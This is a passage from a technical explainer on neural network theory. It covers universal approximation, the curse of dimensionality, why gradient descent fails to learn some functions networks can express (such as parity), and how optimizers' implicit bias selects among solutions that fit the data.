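The biases matter as well. Leshno and colleagues give the example of σ = sin without biases. Every such network outputs 0 at x = 0, but cos 0 = 1, so it can't approximate the cosine on any interval around zero.

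Later versions of the theorem cover networks with many narrow hidden layers instead of one wide one. Hanin and Sellke showed in 2017 that for ReLU networks with n inputs and one output, layers of n + 1 units are enough if the number of layers is unlimited, but layers of n units are not. Sutherland cites a 2020 result by Kidger and Lyons that deep, narrow networks can be universal even with polynomial activations. This is possible because each added layer can raise the degree of the polynomial, as when squaring x² gives x⁴.

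Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, also quotes a version for transformers by Yun and colleagues. The theorem states that transformers can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a compact set. The transformer needs positional encodings, which are numbers added to each token to mark its place, because without them its treatment of a token wouldn't depend on word order.

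This doesn't contradict the earlier result that transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰ without written steps. Yun and colleagues choose the network after the target and the sequence length, while the TC⁰ result is about a single design with a fixed number of layers that has to handle inputs of every length.

### The cost of many inputs

Ten points per unit of length are enough for x². With two inputs, the same spacing divides the unit square into 100 cells, and with ten inputs it divides the ten-dimensional unit cube into 10¹⁰ cells. Sutherland describes a ReLU network with two hidden layers that detects which cell the input is in and outputs a stored value for that cell, so its size grows with the number of cells, and therefore exponentially with the number of inputs. This exponential growth is called the *curse of dimensionality*.

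A better construction can't avoid the curse of dimensionality for arbitrary continuous targets, as a counting argument shows. Suppose each of the 10¹⁰ cells contains a small pyramid, 0.05 high and pointing either up or down. This gives 2 to the power 10¹⁰ different targets, all continuous and none with a slope above 1. Any two of them differ by 0.1 at the centre of some cell, so no single function is within less than 0.05 of both. A network family that approximates every target to within less than 0.05 therefore needs a different function for each one. A family with P 64-bit parameters contains at most 2 to the power 64P functions, so P must be at least 10¹⁰/64, or about 156 million.

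That number is manageable today, but with twenty inputs the same argument gives 1.6 × 10¹⁸. A small greyscale image of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 = 784 inputs, and even cutting each input's range in half produces about 10²³⁶ cells.

The argument applies to any architecture, including deep ones, because it counts only parameter settings. It also implies that Hutter's strange activations can work with so few units only because their parameters have an enormous number of digits.

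### Targets that avoid the cost

Small networks classify handwritten digits well, so that task must be much easier than the worst case. Mathematicians have found several kinds of target function for which this is true.

**Smooth targets.** Hutter gives a bound for functions that have m derivatives of limited size. With r hidden units and n inputs, the error is at most C·r^(−m/n), where C depends on n and m but not on the target. Ignoring C, an error of 0.1 with ten inputs requires 10¹⁰ units for m = 1, 100,000 for m = 2 and ten for m = 10. The constant can be large, so these figures show only how quickly the exponent in the number of units falls as m increases.

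**Targets with little fast oscillation.** Andrew Barron showed in 1993 that if a certain measure of a target's high-frequency content is finite, the bound on the average error falls in proportion to 1/√r, where r is the number of units. Quadrupling the number of units therefore halves the bound, whatever the number of inputs. However, the bound is also proportional to the measure itself, and *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, a post on learning theory, points out that this measure can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. When it does, the curse of dimensionality remains, because the number of units needed to guarantee a given error also grows exponentially.

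The function x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀² has ten inputs, but each term depends on only one of them. Ten of the hand-built networks side by side approximate it with 100 hidden units and a total error of at most 0.025, so 10¹⁰ cells are not needed.

**Targets built in stages.** Some functions apply one simple operation after another, and depth can then save many units. The parabola is an example. Repeating the two-piece function t(x) from the discussion of loops gives finer and finer zigzags, and subtracting suitable amounts of them from x gives the join-the-dots approximation of x²:

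x − t(x)/4 − t(t(x))/16 − t(t(t(x)))/64 − …

This construction comes from a 2017 paper by Dmitry Yarotsky. With seven zigzags, the result has 128 straight pieces and a largest error of about 0.000015. A deep network can compute it with seven layers of three units each. In each layer, two units compute the next zigzag and one carries the running total. A network with a single hidden layer needs at least 127 units to produce 128 pieces.

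*Approximation is expensive* argues that deep networks suit real-world targets because those targets tend to be both smooth and hierarchical. It also concedes that most theorems about depth concern functions too specialised to represent real data. The argument is plausible, but the theorems don't support its assumption about real-world targets. For a task like recognising faces, nobody can write down the target and compute its derivatives or Barron measure.

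### Polynomials are universal too

Weierstrass's theorem, which is a century older, gives polynomials on an interval the same guarantee that neural networks have. Marshall Stone later extended it to several inputs and to many other families of functions. Sutherland notes that if neural networks can do anything, so can decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the input. For example, there exist both a neural network and a gigantic decision tree that approximate how a very smart person would reply to any text of up to 128,000 bytes.

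Universality therefore can't explain why neural networks outperform other methods on images or language, because the other methods have it too. A comparison has to consider how many parameters each method needs, which depends on the target function. A polynomial of degree two computes x² exactly, while a ReLU network only approximates it. Two ReLU units compute |x| exactly, but the best polynomial approximation of degree 100 is still off by almost 0.003 somewhere between −1 and 1.

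The bound for smooth targets doesn't show an advantage for networks either. Hutter's proof approximates the target by a polynomial and then the polynomial by a network, so the network gets the rate that polynomials already have for a similar number of coefficients. Networks do have an advantage for targets in Barron's class. Barron also proved that, when there are many inputs, no sum of functions chosen in advance, such as a fixed list of polynomial terms, can match the 1/√r rate for this class. The advantage comes from adapting the hidden units to the target, which in practice depends on training.

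### What holds on unbounded domains

The theorem covers any bounded region, however large, but the region must be fixed before the network is chosen. The guarantee is false for the whole number line. A sigmoid network with one hidden layer levels off at some constant far to the right, while sin x keeps oscillating between −1 and 1. Whatever that constant is, the network's largest error is at least 1, which is no better than always outputting zero. A ReLU network has the same problem because it ends in a straight line.

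Positive results need either a restricted target or a weaker measure of error. With one input, sigmoid networks can approximate a continuous target on the whole line if the target settles to a constant at each end. Such a target is nearly constant outside a bounded interval, and a finite staircase of steep sigmoids can approximate it inside that interval. With several inputs, one hidden layer of sigmoids, ReLUs or most other common activations can also approximate any continuous target that fades to zero in every direction.

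Hornik and colleagues keep the target general but use a weaker measure of error. If inputs come from a probability distribution on the whole space, then for every tolerance ε, some network is wrong by more than ε with probability less than ε. For example, suppose the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the target is x² and ε is 0.003. About 99.7% of inputs lie between −3 and 3, where around 60 ReLU units with a spacing of 0.1 keep the error to at most 0.0025. The network can be wrong by any amount on the remaining 0.27% of inputs, because their total probability is less than ε.

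A 1991 theorem by Hornik, which Leshno and colleagues quote, gives a stronger version in which the error is an average, such as the mean squared error under the input distribution. It requires a bounded, non-constant activation and a target whose average size, measured the same way, is finite. Larger errors on rare inputs add more to the average, but a network can still be far off on inputs that are rare enough.

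Approximation is harder when the error is added up over the whole space without a probability distribution. In two or more dimensions, a hidden unit has the same value along any line perpendicular to its weights, so it doesn't fall to zero in every direction. Hutter notes that, as a result, every one-hidden-layer network other than the zero function has infinite total size. Its total difference from a target of finite total size, such as a single bump, is therefore also infinite. A second hidden layer solves the problem for a box-shaped bump. Each threshold unit in the first layer tests one side of the box, and a unit in the second layer responds only when the input is on the inner side of all of them. Cybenko obtained a related result by replacing the usual units with ones that output 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside. Sums of shifted and rotated copies of one such unit can approximate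 any function of finite total size over the whole space.

### Data and training

The theorem assumes that the target is already known. The hand-built network needed no training because the formula x² gave the height at every marked point and ruled out unexpected behavior between those points, whereas a learner has only the examples.

Universality doesn't make learning from examples easier. Sutherland proves that a universal family can separate any two finite sets of inputs, so it can fit any yes-or-no labelling of the training data, including a random one. Therefore, no fixed number of examples guarantees a nearly optimal classifier for every possible distribution. Hutter shows similarly that, for numerical outputs, a network with T hidden units and any continuous non-polynomial activation can fit any T distinct examples exactly. Fitting those examples doesn't constrain the network's outputs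 at other inputs.

Hornik and colleagues concluded from their theorem that any failure in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and target. But the first two causes cover most of what makes neural networks difficult. Halverson says that the theorem doesn't specify how many neurons are needed or how to find good parameters.

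| | What the theorem guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Some finite network is large enough for the chosen target, set and tolerance | How large it has to be |
| Data | Nothing, since it takes the whole target as given | How many examples a learner needs, and whether they determine the target |
| Training | Suitable weights exist | Whether gradient descent finds them, and how long it takes |
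| Inputs outside the set | Nothing | What the network outputs there |

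## Functions that a network can express but training does not find

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the Notebooks entry *Expressive Power vs. Learnability* (2024), separates eight claims about a model and a target function. They condense to five:

1. The target is in the hypothesis space.
2. The hypothesis space contains functions as close to the target as anyone likes.
3. As the data grow, the function with the lowest training loss converges to the target.
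4. Some algorithm that runs in reasonable time finds functions that converge to the target.
5. Gradient descent finds them.

The universal approximation theorem establishes the second claim for large enough networks and goes no further.

The third claim can fail even for a universal family, because a large network can fit every training example and be wrong everywhere else. Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020), in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent*, cite proofs of the third claim for certain networks whose number of hidden units grows more slowly than the number of examples. Those proofs don't establish the fourth claim, because they assume that training finds the setting with the lowest loss. Finding that setting can be NP-hard for small networks, meaning that no known algorithm does it in reasonable time in every case.

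### Parity

The first four claims hold and the fifth fails for a simple target called a *parity*. The inputs are strings of d bits, all equally likely, and the label depends on a secret subset of the positions. The label is +1 if the number of ones in those positions is even and −1 if it is odd. For example, if the secret positions are 1, 3 and 4, the input 10110 has three ones there, so its label is −1. There are 2ᵈ parities, one for each subset of positions.

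A small ReLU network computes any parity. Let s be the number of ones in the chosen positions. Then the label is

1 − 2·max(0, s) + 4·max(0, s − 1) − 4·max(0, s − 2) + 4·max(0, s − 3) − …

which gives 1, −1, 1 and −1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each hidden unit computes s by giving weight 1 to the chosen bits and weight 0 to the others. With one more unit for the constant, d + 1 units are enough. For d = 30, that is 31 units and 992 parameters.

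The third claim holds because there are only 2ᵈ inputs, so a large enough sample contains them all. The fourth holds because ordinary algebra finds the chosen positions from far fewer examples. For d = 3, let vᵢ be 1 if position i is chosen and 0 otherwise. If 110 has an odd label, 011 an even one and 001 an odd one, then v₁ + v₂ is odd, v₂ + v₃ is even and v₃ is odd. So v₃ = 1, v₂ = 1 and v₁ = 0. The general method is Gaussian elimination. With 30 bits, 40 random examples determine the answer in about 999 cases out of 1,000.

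### Why the gradient hardly depends on the target

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved that the gradient is nearly the same for almost every parity. Write p(x) for the network's output at its current parameters, h(x) for the label, and g(x) for the list of derivatives of p(x), with one entry per parameter. If the loss is half the average squared error over all inputs, then

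gradient = average of p(x)·g(x) − average of h(x)·g(x)

The first average doesn't involve the target. Whatever the gradient reveals about the chosen positions is therefore in the second average.

The next step uses the fact that any two different parities are *orthogonal*, which means that their product averages to zero over all inputs. Orthogonal functions are the equivalent of perpendicular directions in ordinary space. The product of two different parities is another parity, over the positions that appear in exactly one of them. For example, the parity of positions 1 and 2 times the parity of positions 2 and 3 is the parity of positions 1 and 3. Every such product is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, so its average is zero.

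Now take one parameter and treat its derivative gⱼ(x) as a vector with one entry per input. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared components of a vector along perpendicular directions can't add up to more than its squared length. Here the components are the averages of h(x)·gⱼ(x), so their squares, added over all 2ᵈ parities, come to at most the average of gⱼ(x)². Dividing by 2ᵈ gives the mean over the possible targets, and adding up the parameters gives

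variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/2ᵈ

where G² is the average squared length of g(x).

We can check this with two bits. Suppose the parameter is the output weight of the unit max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). Its derivative is the unit's output, which is 1 for the input 11 and 0 for the other three inputs, so the average of its square is 1/4. The four parities are the constant 1, the parity of each single bit and the parity of both bits. The averages of their products with the derivative are 1/4, −1/4, −1/4 and 1/4. The squares of these averages add up to 1/4, so their mean is 1/16, which equals the bound.

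For d = 30, the variance is at most about a billionth of G². The typical difference between the gradients for two targets is the square root of that, roughly G/33,000, which a computer could still register. But stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a batch of B examples, with an error of around G/√B. Reducing this error to the size of the difference would take about a billion examples per batch, as many as there are possible inputs.

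The bound holds at every parameter setting and for every architecture, so making the network deeper or wider doesn't avoid it. Training fails because the gradient function is almost the same for nearly all targets, so training follows almost the same path for all of them and can't end up at a different parity for each. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stress that local minima are not the cause.

In one experiment, researchers trained networks with one hidden layer of 10·d ReLU units on random parities of d bits. The accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d rose from 5 to 10 to 30. With 30 bits, the network had 300 hidden units, about ten times as many as it needed to express a parity, and its accuracy stayed at chance level for 50,000 steps.

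The variance bound alone doesn't prove that training fails, because with exact arithmetic, training could still use tiny differences between gradients. Formal versions of the argument therefore add a little error to each gradient. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) study networks of polynomial size, trained on gradients that are averaged over all inputs and have random noise of variance at least 2^(−d/10). They prove that, for large d, training for fewer than 2^(d/10) steps can't raise accuracy on random parities more than 2^(−d/10) above one half. For 300 bits, 2^(d/10) is about a billion.

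Parity is hard to learn because there are so many possible targets. If the learner knows that exactly three of the 30 positions count, there are only 4,060 candidates, and the bound becomes G²/4,060. If fifteen positions count, there are 155 million candidates. Abbe and Sandon show that gradient descent on the full average can learn random parities over k positions efficiently only if k stays fixed as d grows.

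### Learning from averages

Gradient descent belongs to a larger class of methods that have the same difficulty. A *statistical query algorithm*, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, receives only averages over the training distribution, not individual examples. One such average is the share of inputs whose first bit is 1 and whose label is +1. Each average may be off by a small tolerance. The entries of a gradient are averages of this kind. For most parities, almost every such average is within the tolerance of the value it would have if the labels were coin flips, so no efficient statistical query algorithm can find the chosen positions. Gaussian elimination can find them because it uses individual labels.

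Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, characterized which classes of targets efficient statistical query algorithms can learn, where learning only means doing slightly better than a trivial predictor. Such an algorithm can learn a class exactly when there is a fixed list of features, of polynomial length, such that for every target in the class some weighted sum of those features does slightly better than trivial. This condition applies even if the algorithm returns a function far more complicated than a weighted sum. No such list exists for parities, so these algorithms can't learn them, even though a network with one hidden layer can compute every parity.

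They prove a similar result for gradient descent on deep networks. If three-layer networks can't do even slightly better than a trivial predictor on a target, then gradient descent can't learn it with a deep network either, even if the deep network can compute it exactly. Their example cuts the interval from 0 to 1 into 2ⁿ equal stripes, labelled alternately +1 and −1. A network with about n layers can make these stripes by repeating the two-piece function t(x) and testing whether the result is above one half, but a shallow network can't. For n = 100, their bound implies that a ten-layer network with 100 units per layer, its output rounded to +1 or −1, is wrong on at least 49.99% of the interval. Gradient descent on a 100-layer network therefore makes almost no progress.

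The theorem assumes inputs spread evenly over a cube, exact gradients over the whole distribution, a smooth activation and a common type of random initialization. The width of the three-layer networks it compares may also grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so the theorem is informative mainly when there are few inputs and the target oscillates extremely fast. Malach and colleagues point out that the theorem does not seem to cover several better-known functions that favour depth, because shallow networks can partly approximate them.

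Showing that a class of functions is hard to learn does not show that any particular function in it is hard. For example, an algorithm that always answers "the parity of all d bits" learns that parity without any data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network, which reads the bits one at a time, can learn it by training. But Shoshani and Shamir (2025) showed in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, slightly perturbed gradient descent fails on every fixed parity over enough positions. Whether gradient descent can find a given function therefore depends on the architecture as well as the function.

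### Training that ends in a straight line

Parity needs dozens of bits before it becomes hard. Holzmüller and Steinwart describe a failure with one input and six training examples:

| x | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

A network with one hidden layer of six ReLU units and a constant at the output can fit all six points exactly. But if every bias starts at zero, as it does by default in TensorFlow and Keras, all the bends start at x = 0, because each unit bends at x = −b/w. The network's initial output is therefore one straight line to the left of 0 and another to the right.

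As long as no bend moves past a data point, each half behaves like the line fitted to a parabola. The gradient is zero once the remaining errors r and the products x·r each sum to zero on each side. In this example the best line on each side is y = 0, since on the right the desired outputs 1, −2 and 1 sum to zero, and so do their products with x, which are 1·1, 2·(−2) and 3·1. Training therefore ends with an output of about zero at every data point and an average squared error of 2.

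Holzmüller and Steinwart explain why a bend usually doesn't move past a data point before that happens. The output weights start smaller than the input weights and receive larger gradients, so they change fastest. They can adjust only the slopes of the two lines. The biases, which move the bends, change much more slowly. If the best lines need almost no change in height, the slopes reach their best values before the bends have moved far. The probability of this failure tends to one as the hidden layer gets wider.

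More data don't help either. Their main theorem has these conditions:

- Inputs near zero are rare or absent.
- The best line on each side passes through the origin.
- The target isn't itself made of two straight halves.
- The width grows with the number of examples, but more slowly, and the step size is at most a constant divided by the width.

Then, with probability tending to one, the network's graph remains a straight line on each side of zero however long training lasts, and its error doesn't shrink to the lowest possible value. This makes the method statistically *inconsistent*. Much simpler methods, such as averaging the outputs of nearby examples, are consistent for every distribution with bounded data.

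The second condition is special, but adding three well-chosen examples to any one-dimensional data set without an input at zero can create a similar trap. Holzmüller and Steinwart also observed the failure in experiments with stochastic gradient descent and with some multidimensional inputs. Starting the biases at random values would probably fix the problem, because the bends would start in different places and training would no longer have to move them all away from zero.

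### Right answers that take too long

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example in which gradient descent is certain to reach the right answer eventually, but may take too long to find it in practice. The input is a list of n heights along a curve made of straight pieces, and the desired output is the change of slope at each point. If f(t) is the height at point t, the correct output there is f(t − 1) − 2·f(t) + f(t + 1).

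A fully connected linear layer, with n² weights, can express this formula. So can a convolution, which applies the same three weights at every point. Neither model has bad local minima, but the number of training steps grows at least like n^3.5 for the full layer and like n³ for the convolution. Ignoring constants, with n = 100 the full layer needs ten million steps and the convolution one million. If the engineer first rescales the convolution's inputs to remove the correlations between neighbouring heights, the number of steps no longer depends on n. All three versions can express the right answer and differ only in their gradient functions.

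In another of their examples, the gradient is useless because the model rounds its output down to the nearest of a fixed set of levels. A small change in the weights almost never changes the output, so the derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Leaving the derivative of the rounding step out of the update avoids this problem, but the resulting rule is no longer gradient descent. The rule provably gets close to the best solution when a smoother step function replaces the rounding, and in their experiment it also worked best for the rounding itself.

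### Models with two parameters

Some unusual activation functions make a network universal with a fixed number of weights. Yarotsky (2024), in *Learnability of high-dimensional targets by two-parameter models and gradient flow*, asks whether training could ever learn targets with so few weights. He describes a target by d numbers, such as its values at d data points, and a model by a smooth map from W parameters to d-dimensional space. Training is gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, from a fixed starting point.

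With W = 1 and d = 2, the model is a curve in a plane. Gradient flow moves along the curve in one direction until going further would no longer bring it closer to the target. It can reach only targets on the curve or at a limit of one of its ends. A target drawn from a smooth distribution has zero probability of being at one of these points.

With two parameters, however, Yarotsky constructs a model for any probability distribution over targets and any d that learns a random target with probability as close to one as desired. The construction repeatedly divides the target space into smaller boxes, without end, and no single formula built from elementary functions expresses it. He conjectures that no two-parameter model given by such a formula could learn targets with probability this close to one, and proves this for most types of formula.

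Even this model fails on targets arbitrarily close to the ones it learns. Yarotsky proves that every target has unlearnable targets this close to it whenever the number of parameters, W, is smaller than the number of values to match, d. Under a mild condition on the starting parameters, there is also a ball of targets that training can't reach. They lie perpendicular to every direction in which the model can initially move, so each small move raises the loss and the model stays where it is. When W is at least d, a simple linear model learns every target. Large networks usually have more parameters than values to match, so these theorems mainly limit models with very few parameters.

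### When gradient descent does succeed

The strongest positive result, from Abbe and Sandon, concerns stochastic gradient descent with one example per step. If some algorithm learns a class of targets in polynomial time from polynomially many examples, then there is a polynomial-size network, with suitable starting weights, that stochastic gradient descent trains to practically the same accuracy in polynomially many steps. The starting weights don't depend on which target in the class is the true one. For any fixed polynomial time limit, a single set of starting weights works for every problem that is learnable within the limit.

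This includes parity, which doesn't contradict the variance bound because the bound applies to the gradient averaged over all inputs. The gradient for a single example depends directly on that example's label, and a network that can store the labels in its weights can carry out something like Gaussian elimination.

Such a network works like a computer. Its starting weights encode a learning algorithm, and the gradient steps write data into its memory. Engineers start networks from random weights, which encode no such program, so the theorem doesn't imply that ordinary training will learn parity. But it does show that stochastic gradient descent can learn parity from some starting weights. A general proof of failure therefore has to assume something about the starting point, the noise or the batch size.

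Holzmüller and Steinwart cite several proofs from 2018 and 2019 that gradient descent from an ordinary random start reaches zero training loss with high probability, under mild conditions on the data, if there are far more hidden units than training examples. The six-point example doesn't contradict these proofs. One of them, for instance, applies to networks whose bends start at random positions.

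Zero training loss doesn't guarantee good predictions on new inputs. Mücke and Steinwart proved in 2019 that large enough networks have some zero-loss weight settings that predict well and others that predict very badly, so how well a trained network predicts depends on which kind training finds.

Parity also becomes learnable when the training data include intermediate results. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed this with inputs made of k small pictures, each of a sloping line. The label is whether the number of downward-sloping lines is odd or even. When the whole system was trained on this label alone, it learned the task for k = 1 and k = 2 but not for k = 3, even after 20,000 steps. When the training data also included the direction of each slope, it learned every case they tried, up to k = 4, within 2,500 steps.

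A transformer can write out intermediate results as steps. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that gradient-based training on parities over k positions needs many iterations if it uses only the final answers. If the training data contain the correct steps and the model predicts each step from the correct earlier ones, a single gradient update is enough.

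The steps help so much because each one has far fewer candidates than the whole parity. With 30 bits there are about a billion possible parities, but a step that combines only two values, each an input bit or an earlier result, has fewer than 2,000 possibilities. However, somebody has to supply the steps, and for a parity this requires knowing the chosen positions.

### What transformers learn in practice

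Transformers trained without written steps also have trouble with parity, even in its simplest form, where the output depends on every bit. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) cite a 2022 proof that a transformer can compute this parity and experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which training failed to find it. They look for the cause in *sensitivity*, the number of bits in an input that would change the output if flipped one at a time.

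For the parity of all N bits, every input has sensitivity N. For the majority function, which is 1 if more than half of the bits are ones, most long inputs have sensitivity zero. With five bits, 12 of the 32 inputs have sensitivity zero because they contain at most one 1 or at most one 0, and the other 20 have sensitivity 3.

Kövér and colleagues prove that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with low sensitivity on many inputs. Parity and other functions with no inputs of sensitivity zero occupy zero volume in parameter space, so a randomly initialised transformer has probability zero of computing one. In their experiments, randomly initialised transformers had mostly low sensitivities, and this tendency persisted after training. The transformers reliably learned majority.

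The conclusion that parity is provably unlearnable depends on a strict definition of learning. In the one-parameter model y = w·x, a random start also has probability zero of hitting w = 2, yet gradient descent can get arbitrarily close to 2. Getting close isn't enough for the transformer because a single setting of the parameters has to be right, by a fixed margin, for inputs of every length. By the same standard, a transformer can't learn to report the first bit of its input. The theorem therefore explains why a solution may break down as inputs get longer, but it doesn't settle what training can find for inputs of, say, 40 bits, where the experiments are better evidence.

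The same gap appears in tasks that chain several look-ups, such as finding the employer of the mother of somebody's teacher. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reviews this literature and reports that transformers can express such compositions surprisingly easily. Yet experiments have repeatedly found these compositions hard to learn by gradient-based training, in language models as well as in older networks. The paper adds that the hardness theorems usually cover only the worst function in a class, and imply little about the function an engineer wants.

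Multiplying long numbers is a more familiar case. In 47 × 86 = 4,042, the tens digit depends on all four input digits. The sum 4·6 + 7·8 is 80, and the carry from 7·6 = 42 adds 4 to make 84, so the tens digit is 4. With longer numbers, a middle digit depends on many more products and a chain of carries. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examines a transformer that did learn the task, through training that starts with written steps and gradually removes them. This model had the long-range connections between digits that multiplication requires. Standard training, in which the model learns to predict each next digit of the answer, doesn't push the parameters towards those connections, although a suitable inductive bias can correct this.

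*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) rejects this diagnosis, arguing that the distant connections arise only because transformers read numbers as a one-dimensional sequence. If the products of the digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters that repeats one local operation is enough. The two accounts recommend different remedies, but they are compatible. The 321-parameter model has a different hypothesis space and gradient function from the transformer's, and its designers built much of the long multiplication method into it before training, so its success doesn't show that ordinary training would find the transformer's own solution.

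## How the state space and the gradient choose among solutions that fit

A large hypothesis space usually contains many functions that fit the training data exactly, so zero loss doesn't determine which one training returns. That depends on the learner's *inductive bias*, its tendency to select some of these functions over others. When this tendency comes from the training procedure rather than from a term added to the loss, researchers call it *implicit bias*.

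A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is the input (1, 2) with the answer 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly. For the new input (1, 0) the prediction is w₁, which can be any number, since w₂ can always make up the difference. Three ways of training the model give three different predictions:

| Training procedure | Final weights | Prediction for (1, 0) | Euclidean length | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
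|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero | (1, 2) | 1 | **2.24** | 3 | 2 |
| Each weight a difference of two squares, starting very near zero | about (0, 2.5) | about 0 | 2.5 | **2.5** | 2.5 |
| Steps that use only the sign of the gradient | (5/3, 5/3) | 5/3 | 2.36 | 3.33 | **1.67** |

The hypothesis space is the same in all three cases, but each procedure ends at the fit that minimizes a different measure of size, shown in bold.

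### Gradient descent finds the nearest fit

The gradient of the squared error is 2·(prediction − 5)·(1, 2). At (0, 0) it is (−10, −20), so one step of size 0.1 leads to (1, 2). Smaller steps lead to the same point because every step is a multiple of the training input. This keeps the weights on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2), and only one point on that line fits the data. That line is perpendicular to the line of perfect fits, so training ends at the fit closest to the start. From (3, 0), it would end at (3.4, 0.8).

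The same holds for any linear model with squared error and fewer examples than weights, as Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) explain in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*. If gradient descent reaches zero loss, it ends at the fit nearest its starting point. When all the weights start at zero, that is the fit with the smallest Euclidean length, called the *least-norm solution*. The step size and the choice of random batches don't affect the result.

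### Small starting values and sparse solutions

The weights can also be written as w₁ = p₁² − q₁² and w₂ = p₂² − q₂², with training adjusting p₁, q₁, p₂ and q₂ instead. The weights can still be any pair of numbers, but the gradient function is different. The derivative of p² is 2p, so each p grows at a rate proportional to its current size. Because the second input is twice the first, p₂ grows by twice the percentage that p₁ does in each step.

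Suppose all four parameters start at 0.01 and the steps are very small. By the time the prediction reaches 5, p₁ has grown by a factor of 12.6 and p₂ by the square of that, about 158. The q's have shrunk to nearly zero. The final weights are (0.016, 2.492), so nearly all of the prediction comes from the second input.

The starting value, α, controls how strong this effect is. Starting at 0.1 gives (0.155, 2.42), starting at 1 gives (0.92, 2.04), and starting at 10 gives (1.00, 2.00), the same answer as ordinary gradient descent. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, found the exact rule for any number of weights. Among all weights that fit the data, training returns those with the smallest value of

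Q(w) = α² · [q(w₁/α²) + q(w₂/α²) + …], where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

For large α, Q is nearly proportional to the sum of the squared weights. As α shrinks, a rescaled Q approaches the sum of the weights' absolute values, known as the ℓ₁ norm. Minimising this norm tends to give *sparse* solutions, in which most weights are zero.

The theorem assumes that all parameters start at α, that the steps are infinitely small and that training reaches zero loss. The starting value may also have to be extremely small. If the training input were (1, 1.1) instead of (1, 2), the two growth rates would be almost equal, and starting at 0.01 would give weights of about (1.30, 3.36). Bringing w₁ down to 0.016 would take a starting value of about 10⁻¹³. Woodworth and colleagues suggest that the need for such small starting values is a reason the small-start limit is hard to observe in experiments.

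Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) extends the analysis to finite step sizes, with or without random batches, and to networks that form each weight by multiplying more than two parameters. It gives step sizes small enough for convergence and relates the result to a weighted ℓ₁ norm. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) covers unequal starting values, which change the measure that training minimises.

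### Sign steps and Adam

Adam, a common optimiser for language models, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If the gradient changes slowly, the result is close to the gradient's sign. A simplified Adam that uses only the sign moves every weight by the same amount, up or down. In the example, both weights have to increase, so they stay equal, and solving w + 2w = 5 gives (5/3, 5/3). The step size has to shrink towards the end, or the weights keep jumping back and forth over the solution.

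The simplification is fairly close to the real algorithm. In the experiments of *Dissecting Adam* (2017), taking signs was by far the most important part of Adam. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) also proved a result for Adam and two related optimisers that start from zero, ignoring the small *stability constant* that Adam adds to the divisor. The result uses a list of signs, found by multiplying each training input by its answer, adding up the products and taking the sign of every entry. If weights equal to these signs give predictions proportional to the right answers, all three optimisers converge to a multiple of the signs. Here the products are (5, 10), the signs are (1, 1) and the prediction is 3, which is proportional to the right answer, 5. The condition always holds when there is only one training example.

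Wilson and colleagues then constructed data on which this solution fails. The label is +1 or −1, with more positive than negative examples. The first input equals the label, the next two are always 1, and each training example also has a few inputs that are zero in all the others. The sign solution gives the first three inputs the same weight, τ, so a new example scores τ·(label + 2). Positive examples score 3τ and negative ones score τ, so the model labels both as positive. The solution that gradient descent finds on the same data classifies every new example correctly.

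They also found that Adam and other adaptive methods gave worse results on new data than plain gradient methods in four image and language tasks. Those networks were small by today's standards, so the experiments are weak evidence about Adam in current models, but they do show that the choice of optimiser can change what a network learns.

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on three versions of a digit-recognition task, one after another. Afterwards, the network's average accuracy across all three was higher when it was trained with Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how parameters interact, than with plain gradient descent or a version of Adam. They conclude that the optimiser affects which functions a model can learn in practice. In the terms used here, it changes the reachable set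 but not the hypothesis space.

Optimisers don't always find the smallest fit by their own measure of size. Sign descent takes the steepest step when a step's length is measured by its largest entry, as Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020) note in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, and (5/3, 5/3) is the smallest fit by that measure. But in a squared-error counterexample from Gunasekar and colleagues, with three weights, two training examples and a less common measure of length, steepest descent ended at different fits for different step sizes. Even infinitely small steps didn't lead to the smallest fit.

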